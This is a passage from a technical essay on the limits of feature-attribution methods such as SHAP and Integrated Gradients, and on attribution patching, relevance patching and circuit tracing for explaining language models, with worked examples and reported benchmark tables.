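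With a single feature, completeness requires the score to equal the output at the input minus the output at the baseline, which is 0 for all three models. SHAP and Integrated Gradients both give 0. But more income helps the applicant under the first model, hurts under the second and makes no difference under the third.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this can happen for any behaviour near the input and any score. Their theorem covers every attribution method that satisfies completeness and a property they call linearity. Linearity means that if a model only adds up separate functions of single features, each feature gets the score its own function would get alone. Integrated Gradients has both properties, and so does the common version of SHAP that replaces missing features independently. The proof uses only these two properties, so it applies to both methods even though SHAP queries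 the model from outside and Integrated Gradients runs backward passes. Linearity extends the income example to many features, because adding functions of other features doesn't change income's score.

The theorem also has two conditions. First, the baseline, or at least part of it if it consists of many records, must lie outside the range of values the user cares about. In the example, that range is 1.5 to 2.5 and the baseline is 0. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the range with straight-line pieces outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition.

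The conclusion concerns a user who sees only the scores and has to decide between two kinds of behaviour, such as rising and falling. Let the specificity be the probability of answering "rising" for the rising model on which the user does worst, and let the sensitivity be the same for "falling" and the falling models. Then

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1 .$$

A coin flip achieves 1. Methods with both properties exist, contrary to Sarpong and Commey's summary of the theorem. The theorem limits what a user can infer from these methods' scores.

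This result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that scores mislead for the networks people train. Bilodeau and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence on that point. They compare the sign of the score with the sign of the slope at $x = 1$ in a simple family of models, $ax^2 - x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. If the baseline values average 0 and their squares average between 0.5 and 1, the signs differ in at least 28% of cases.

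They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether explanation methods could tell if raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and if the output responded unusually strongly to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all of these tests. On tabular data, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better. On images, every method was close to guessing, but this is weaker evidence against the methods than it may seem. The experiment changed single pixels by at most a tenth of their range, and did not test the regions that people look for in heat maps.

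Bilodeau and colleagues mention researchers studying clinical trials who took a Shapley value near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on a treatment's measured benefit. A rule that is either applied or dropped has only two values, so the theorem as Bilodeau and colleagues state it doesn't cover this case. The inference is still unsafe, because a rule's Shapley value is 0 if it raises the benefit by 1 when a second rule is absent and lowers it by 1 when the second rule is present.

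### Assumptions and direct queries that help

The scores can become informative again if the user knows more about the model. If the model is linear, dividing each score by the feature's distance from the baseline gives the exact weight. It can also be enough to know that the output always moves in the same direction as income rises, whatever the other features are, even if the user doesn't know which direction. All nonzero terms in the Shapley formula for income then have the same sign, as do all nonzero slopes along the Integrated Gradients path. A positive score for someone above the baseline income therefore means that the model favours higher incomes. The rising and falling models in the example violate this assumption because both change direction at 1.5.

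Moving the baseline into the range of interest also helps. With a baseline of 1.5 instead of 0, the rising model's score is 0.5, the falling model's is −0.5 and the flat model's is 0. For extremely small changes, the plain gradient is enough. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it always correctly shows whether the output responds to a feature within a sufficiently small range.

The user can also query the model directly about the change in question instead of relying on scores. Running the three income models at 2.5 gives 2.5, 1.5 and 2, which shows whether a raise of 0.5 would help. Finding out whether the output responds anywhere in a range takes more queries, because a narrow spike could lie between the values tested. No finite number of queries can rule out such a spike without some limit on how steep the model can be.

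Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many model evaluations a test needs under such a limit. Suppose the output is zero at the input and can change by at most 1 for each unit of change in a feature. The user wants to know whether the output ever reaches 0.01 when ten features each rise by up to 0.05. The test draws random values for all ten features and reports a response if any output is above zero. It never raises a false alarm, and they say it detects over 90% of real responses with roughly 20,000 evaluations.

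That figure is too low for some models. If the output peaks at 0.01 in the middle of the range, it must be above zero within 0.01 on either side, which is 40% of the range for each feature. If the peak is at the upper end for every feature, only one side falls inside the range, and the share is 20%. A random query then lands near the peak with probability $0.2^{10}$, or about one in ten million, so it takes about 22 million queries to have a 90% chance of detecting it. With a single feature, 11 queries are enough for the same chance, even if the peak is at the end.

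The number of queries needed depends mainly on how specific the question is. Ivanovs and colleagues describe a classifier that recognized horses in a standard photo collection by a copyright tag on some of the horse pictures. Once someone suspects the tag, they can paste it onto a photo of a car and run the classifier once to see whether it reports a horse.

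## Backward signals inside language models

Pasting a copyright tag onto a photograph tests whether an image classifier relies on the tag. Researchers who study language models run a similar test inside the network by overwriting what one part computes and measuring how the output changes. They can then check an estimate from backpropagation against the measured effect, which is usually not available for saliency maps.

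A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. In a transformer, the usual design, each token has a list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. Attention heads carry information from one token's stream to another's. MLP blocks, made of neurons like those in an image classifier, process each token's stream separately.

### Replacing one activation

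Activation patching needs two prompts that differ in one respect. In a task called indirect object identification, the original prompt might be "Then, Tom and Anna went to the park. Tom gave a ball to", which should continue with "Anna". The patch prompt swaps the two names, so it should continue with "Tom". The researcher runs the model on both prompts and stores what every component computes. A third run uses the original prompt again, but with one component's activation replaced by its value from the patch prompt. (Some studies go the other way and restore the original activation in a run on the altered prompt.)

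Let $a$ be the component's activation on the original prompt and $a'$ its activation on the patch prompt. Let $M$ be a measure of the output, such as the logit of "Anna" minus the logit of "Tom". The component's effect is

$$\Delta = M(a') - M(a),$$

where all later layers respond to the new value as they normally would.

Each component needs its own run. In the models that Li and Subramani (2026) examine in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, the number of attention heads and MLP blocks ranges from 234 to 1,188, but the number of neurons in the MLP blocks is between 229,376 and 350,208. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, replaces all these runs with an estimate:

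$$\hat\Delta = (a' - a) \cdot \frac{\partial M}{\partial a}.$$

One forward pass on each prompt and one backward pass give the estimates for all components. The calculation is the same as gradient times input, except that it measures the distance to a second prompt instead of to zero. *AtP\** (2024) recommends using the estimates to choose which components to patch exactly.

Even exact patching only measures how the output depends on a component. A component can affect the output without carrying the signal, like the second pixel in the model with the glare. A patch also combines activations from two prompts, so the later layers may receive a mixture that no real text would produce.

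### Saturation and cancellation

The estimate assumes that the slope at $a$ holds all the way to $a'$. An attention head shows how badly this can fail. The head divides its attention among tokens with a softmax, and for two tokens the first one's share is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}},$$

where $s$ is the difference between their scores. Suppose the head's share of attention on "Anna" is what it adds to the logit difference, and the patch changes $s$ from 6 to −6. The share drops from 0.998 to 0.002, so the exact effect is about −1. But the softmax is nearly flat at $s = 6$, with a slope of 0.0025. Multiplying that slope by the distance of −12 gives −0.03, more than thirty times too small. This is the saturation that affects image classifiers too.

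The estimate can also be too large. If attention starts out evenly divided and the patch raises $s$ from 0 to 6, the slope of 0.25 gives an estimate of 1.5, but the share rises by only about 0.5.

Cancellation hides a component in a different way. Suppose a component adds its activation directly to the output, and a later layer subtracts the same amount, but never more than 1:

$$M(a) = a - \min(a, 1).$$

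At $a = 0.5$ the two routes cancel, so the slope and the estimate are zero. But patching $a$ to 3 raises the output by 2, because the later layer no longer fully cancels the increase from the other route.

In *AtP\**, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found two classes of failure that make attribution patching overlook important components. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) summarize these as cancellation and a mismatch of activation regions, in which the patched value lies where the function behaves differently, as in the first softmax example. Both problems can be remedied with fairly little extra computation. The softmax is a short formula, so a program can compute the new attention shares exactly and use the gradient only for the layers above. For cancellation, the program can repeat the backward pass with one route blocked. In the example, blocking the later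 layer gives a slope of 1 and an estimate of 2.5, which is somewhat too high but no longer hides the component.

Kramár and colleagues propose a revised method, AtP\*, with two changes to address the two classes of failure. They report that plain attribution patching clearly outperformed the other fast approximations they examined, and that AtP\* improved on it significantly. They also provide a way to bound the probability that the results still miss an important component. For a filter, this matters more than average accuracy, because the components it discards will not be tested exactly.

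### Relevance patching

Relevance patching (RelP) keeps the formula for attribution patching but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) uses the z-rule for linear layers, where it gives the same result as gradient times input. The two methods therefore differ only at the transformer's non-linear steps, where the relevance rules hold part of the calculation constant during the backward pass.

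| Step | What it computes | What the rule holds constant |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization | Subtracts the average and divides by the spread | The divisor |
| GELU activation | $z\,\Phi(z)$, a smooth relative of the ReLU | $\Phi(z)$ |
| Multiplicative gate | The product of two signals | Half of the product |
| Attention | A weighted sum over tokens | The attention weights |

These rules are meant to conserve relevance. Doubling all the inputs of a normalization layer leaves its output unchanged, so gradient times input adds up to zero there, whatever the output is. The rule for normalization holds the divisor constant, which makes the layer linear, so the scores add up to the output. A gate that multiplies 3 by 2 outputs 6, but gradient times input assigns 6 to each signal, or 12 in total. The rule for gates halves both scores.

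Conservation does not guarantee that the coefficients will predict the effect of a patch. At $z = 2$, the GELU rule uses the ratio of output to input, 0.977, which is the average slope between 0 and 2, so the rule is exact for a patch that sets $z$ to 0. A patch that sets $z$ to −2 lowers the output by 2.0, but the relevance rule predicts a fall of 3.9 and the gradient a fall of 4.3. Whether the rules help on real prompts has to be tested.

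Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both estimates with exact patching on 100 pairs of indirect-object prompts, without using the attention rule from the table. Each cell below gives the correlation with the exact effects, first for attribution patching and then for RelP.

| Model | MLP outputs | Attention outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 / 0.992 | 0.979 / 0.962 | 0.753 / 0.968 |
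| GPT-2 Medium | 0.551 / 0.993 | 0.961 / 0.982 | 0.671 / 0.884 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 / 0.956 | 0.461 / 0.965 | 0.740 / 0.853 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507 / 0.967 | 0.981 / 0.986 | 0.728 / 0.898 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501 / 0.948 | 0.879 / 0.903 | 0.695 / 0.874 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717 / 0.981 | 0.933 / 0.965 | 0.684 / 0.922 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 / 0.622 | 0.395 / 0.569 | 0.230 / 0.549 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 / 0.952 | 0.942 / 0.956 | 0.391 / 0.769 |

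RelP did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons, and the improvement for MLP outputs is very large. This is much stronger evidence than relevance propagation had for images, because the scores are compared with a measured effect. The rank-1 theorem of Sixt and colleagues also doesn't apply here, since the z-rule keeps negative contributions.

However, RelP's correlations were lowest for Qwen2-7B, the largest model in the test, and all eight models performed the same simple task. Correlation also doesn't measure scale, so estimates that were all half the true size would still have a correlation of 1 with the true values.

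In a second experiment, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues looked for the circuits, small sets of components that together produce a behaviour, that Pythia-70M uses to match a verb to a singular or plural subject. The components were features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions that are easier to interpret than neurons. About 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, while roughly 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half. RelP's circuits preserved the behaviour about as well as those found with Integrated Gradients, which needed ten steps.

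Two methods can do equally well on such a test and still choose different components. Li and Subramani compared RelP with EAP-IG, a form of attribution patching that averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts. They tested both on six tasks and five models, keeping the top 10% of components for each example. On a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical), the two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23, less than the 0.56 overlap between EAP-IG's own circuits for two different tasks.

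### A second-order correction

Zhang and Wang use a longer Taylor expansion to find out where attribution patching goes wrong. With $\delta = a' - a$, the exact effect is

$$\Delta = \frac{\partial M}{\partial a} \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^T H\, \delta + \text{remainder},$$

where the matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives of $M$ and describes how the slope changes. Attribution patching keeps only the first term. A program can calculate the second term without writing out $H$, by running one more backward pass through the gradient calculation.

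Most of the error comes from the layers after the patched component. The curvature of the whole network along the patch was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting with the neuron's own curvature produced errors above 750%, which was worse than making no correction.

In the first softmax example, adding the second term, −0.18, improves the estimate from −0.03 to −0.21, but the exact effect is −1. The change in $s$ is too large for one expansion. Zhang and Wang therefore also divide the path into equal steps and apply the correction at each one. Four steps bring the estimate to −1.04.

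They tested the corrections on the five components with the largest exact effects. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the range of exact effects. The "names" task again uses prompts with swapped names, and the "facts" task replaces one word of a factual prompt with a random token.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated Gradients, ten steps |
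|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | Too costly |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 |

Zhang and Wang write that the one-step correction reduces the error for attention heads by 72–90%, but most of the reductions in their main results are smaller. Across 14 combinations of model and task, the error fell by 4–62% in twelve and by 92% in one. In the remaining combination, Pythia-410M on the names task, the correction overshot and doubled the error.

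In the results on facts, the two multi-step methods agree almost perfectly with each other on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-410M, yet both remain far from exact patching. This is puzzling because both should approach the exact effect as the number of steps grows. For Integrated Gradients, this follows from completeness, applied to the path from $a$ to $a'$. The gap may come from something other than curvature between the steps, such as a difference between the intervention the methods approximate and the one used as the standard.

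Zhang and Wang also propose a reliability score, the size of the second term divided by the size of the first, to identify estimates that should not be trusted. The score is about 6 in the softmax example. An attention head in GPT-2's fifth layer ranked seventh by exact effect but twenty-seventh by attribution patching. Its score was 1.32, and the correction moved it up to twelfth. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged components had such errors.

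The score and the correction both depend on the function being smooth. In the cancellation example, which consists of straight pieces, the first and second terms are both zero. The method flags any component whose estimate is exactly zero, but the correction then adds nothing.

A more serious objection is that the correction takes more computation than exact patching. According to Zhang and Wang, correcting one component takes a forward pass and two backward passes, and the reliability score already contains the correction term. Exact patching takes a single forward pass for the same component, so running the exact intervention seems simpler for a short list of doubtful components. The analysis is still valuable because it locates the source of the error.

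It is also unclear which of the three remedies is best. Zhang and Wang leave AtP\* and RelP out of their comparison because those methods score components at a different level of detail. The RelP experiments compare RelP with plain attribution patching and Integrated Gradients, but not with AtP\*.

### Robot controllers and cell models

Researchers can check the estimate on each new model by patching exactly, and the result does not hold for every model. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) studied two models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They altered the instructions in five ways, including replacing words with synonyms, reversing directions such as "left" and "right", and deleting the text. They computed attribution-patching estimates on 10,000 recorded moments of robot tasks and patched some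 layers exactly.

For the model GR00T N1.7, the estimates correlated at 0.946 with the exact effects. For π0.5, the correlation was 0.089, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Reversed directions produced the most misleading estimates in π0.5. In four of its layers, the estimated effect was close to zero or slightly positive, while the exact effect was strongly negative. Leaving out these four layers raised the correlation only to 0.097, so they do not explain the whole failure.

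Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that the linear approximation breaks down over the many non-linear steps between an early layer and the output. They may be right, but GR00T N1.7 has many such steps too. The models also differ in how the instruction reaches the part that plans movements, and in many other ways, so two cases aren't enough to identify the cause. The two cases do show that the correlation needs to be checked on each model, even if it was good on another.

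Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, compared relevance propagation with other methods on transformers that identify a cell's type from the activity of its genes. They removed genes from each cell in two orders, from most to least relevant and from least to most relevant, and recorded the logit as they did so. The score in the table is the area under the logit curve for the second order minus the area for the first. A good explanation has a high score, and a negative score means that the logit fell more when they removed the genes rated least relevant first.

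| Method | Cell2Sentence (Pythia-410M) | Cell2Sentence (Gemma2-2B) | scGPT (blood) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance propagation, attention weights held constant | 1.198 | 1.085 | 4.948 |
| Relevance propagation, another attention rule | 1.283 | 0.945 | 5.140 |
| Gradient times input | −0.600 | −0.121 | 0.268 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.160 | 0.068 | −1.576 |
| Random scores | 0.013 | 0.005 | −0.008 |

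Gradient times input did worse than random scores on two of the three models. Since the z-rule reduces to gradient times input in a ReLU network without biases, this again suggests that relevance propagation does better in transformers because of its special rules for normalization, attention and activation functions. The comparison somewhat favours relevance propagation, because the researchers chose its rules for each model using the same score they used to compare the methods. It is also a deletion test on the input, so it has the usual problem of unnatural inputs, and it does not compare each score with an exact effect.

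The same study includes one check that is closer to patching. The researchers took another model, which predicts how a cell responds when a gene is altered, and removed the input that identifies the altered gene. The absolute relevance of that input had a rank correlation of 0.814 with the absolute changes in the output.

Agreement among backward methods does not replace such checks. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) scored 116 features of GPT-2 Small for their role in judging whether a film review is positive. The scores from SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input had rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with one another. When the researchers changed the features inside the model, the best method's scores had a correlation of only 0.28 with the size of the effects and no reliable relation to their direction.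 Part of this gap may arise because the attribution methods explained a small classifier trained on the features, while the interventions measured GPT-2's own preference for "wonderful" over "awful".

### Circuit tracing

The corrections described so far are meant to approximate a non-linear model more closely. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) instead build a replacement model in which the backward calculation is exact, and use it to study an 18-layer language model.

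The replacement model uses a cross-layer transcoder in place of the MLP blocks. This separate network is trained to produce the same outputs as the blocks, but with interpretable features instead of neurons. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to several later ones. For a given prompt, the attention weights and the normalization layers' divisors are also frozen at their values on that prompt. As the blog post *Paper of the Day* explains, this makes all interactions between features linear. The backward pass stops at each feature's activation function, so a score measures only the direct effect of one feature on another.

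Suppose a feature's input is 1.5 times the activation of feature A, plus 0.5 times that of feature B, plus a constant of 0.3, called an error node, for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. If A is 2 and B is 1, the input is 3.8. Multiplying each gradient by its activation gives shares of 3 for A and 0.5 for B, and the error node contributes the remaining 0.3. These shares are exact because the function is a weighted sum. *circuit-tracer*, an open-source program, computes such direct effects among all active features, error nodes, input tokens and output logits, and draws them as a graph.

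The graph is exact only for the frozen replacement model, and freezing can hide effects that exist in the original model. Suppose feature A writes 3 into one position of the residual stream, feature B writes 4 into another, and normalization divides both numbers by their combined length, which is 5. A third feature reads only the second position and gets 4/5, or 0.8. In the frozen model, the divisor stays at 5, so A has no effect on this feature. But if A is removed from the original model, the length falls from 5 to 4 and the feature's value rises from 0.8 to 1. The plain gradient, which accounts for the changing divisor, would predict an increase of 0.29 rather than the actual 0.2.

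Because attention is frozen, the graph can show that information about "Anna" moved from one token to another, but not why the head attended to the source token. Knowledge Atlas, a collection of reading notes, lists this among the method's limits and says that only about 25% of prompts yield a satisfying insight.

### From the replacement to the original model

A claim about the original model therefore needs evidence beyond the graph. The error nodes should account for little of the result, since they contain whatever the features could not explain. Even then, a transcoder that closely reproduces the MLP blocks' outputs may compute them differently. The best available test is to change a feature's contribution inside the original model, let attention and normalization change in response, and see whether the later features and the output change as the graph predicts. *circuit-tracer* includes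 tools for setting features to chosen values, which its developers present as a way to validate a circuit.

An intervention can confirm that a set of components matters without showing that it is the mechanism for a particular task. Li and Subramani removed circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP blocks and measured the loss of accuracy. For circuits found with EAP-IG, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. For circuits found with RelP, the difference was 5.4 points. This resembles the class-insensitive maps of image classifiers, but the backward rule need not be the cause here, because the circuits consisted largely of the same MLP blocks and removing them damaged several tasks.

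Circuits of single neurons, by contrast, were specific to their task but inconsistent across examples. Removing them hurt their own task far more than other tasks. But in the median case, only about 4% of the neurons in one example's circuit were among those that recurred in at least half of the examples.
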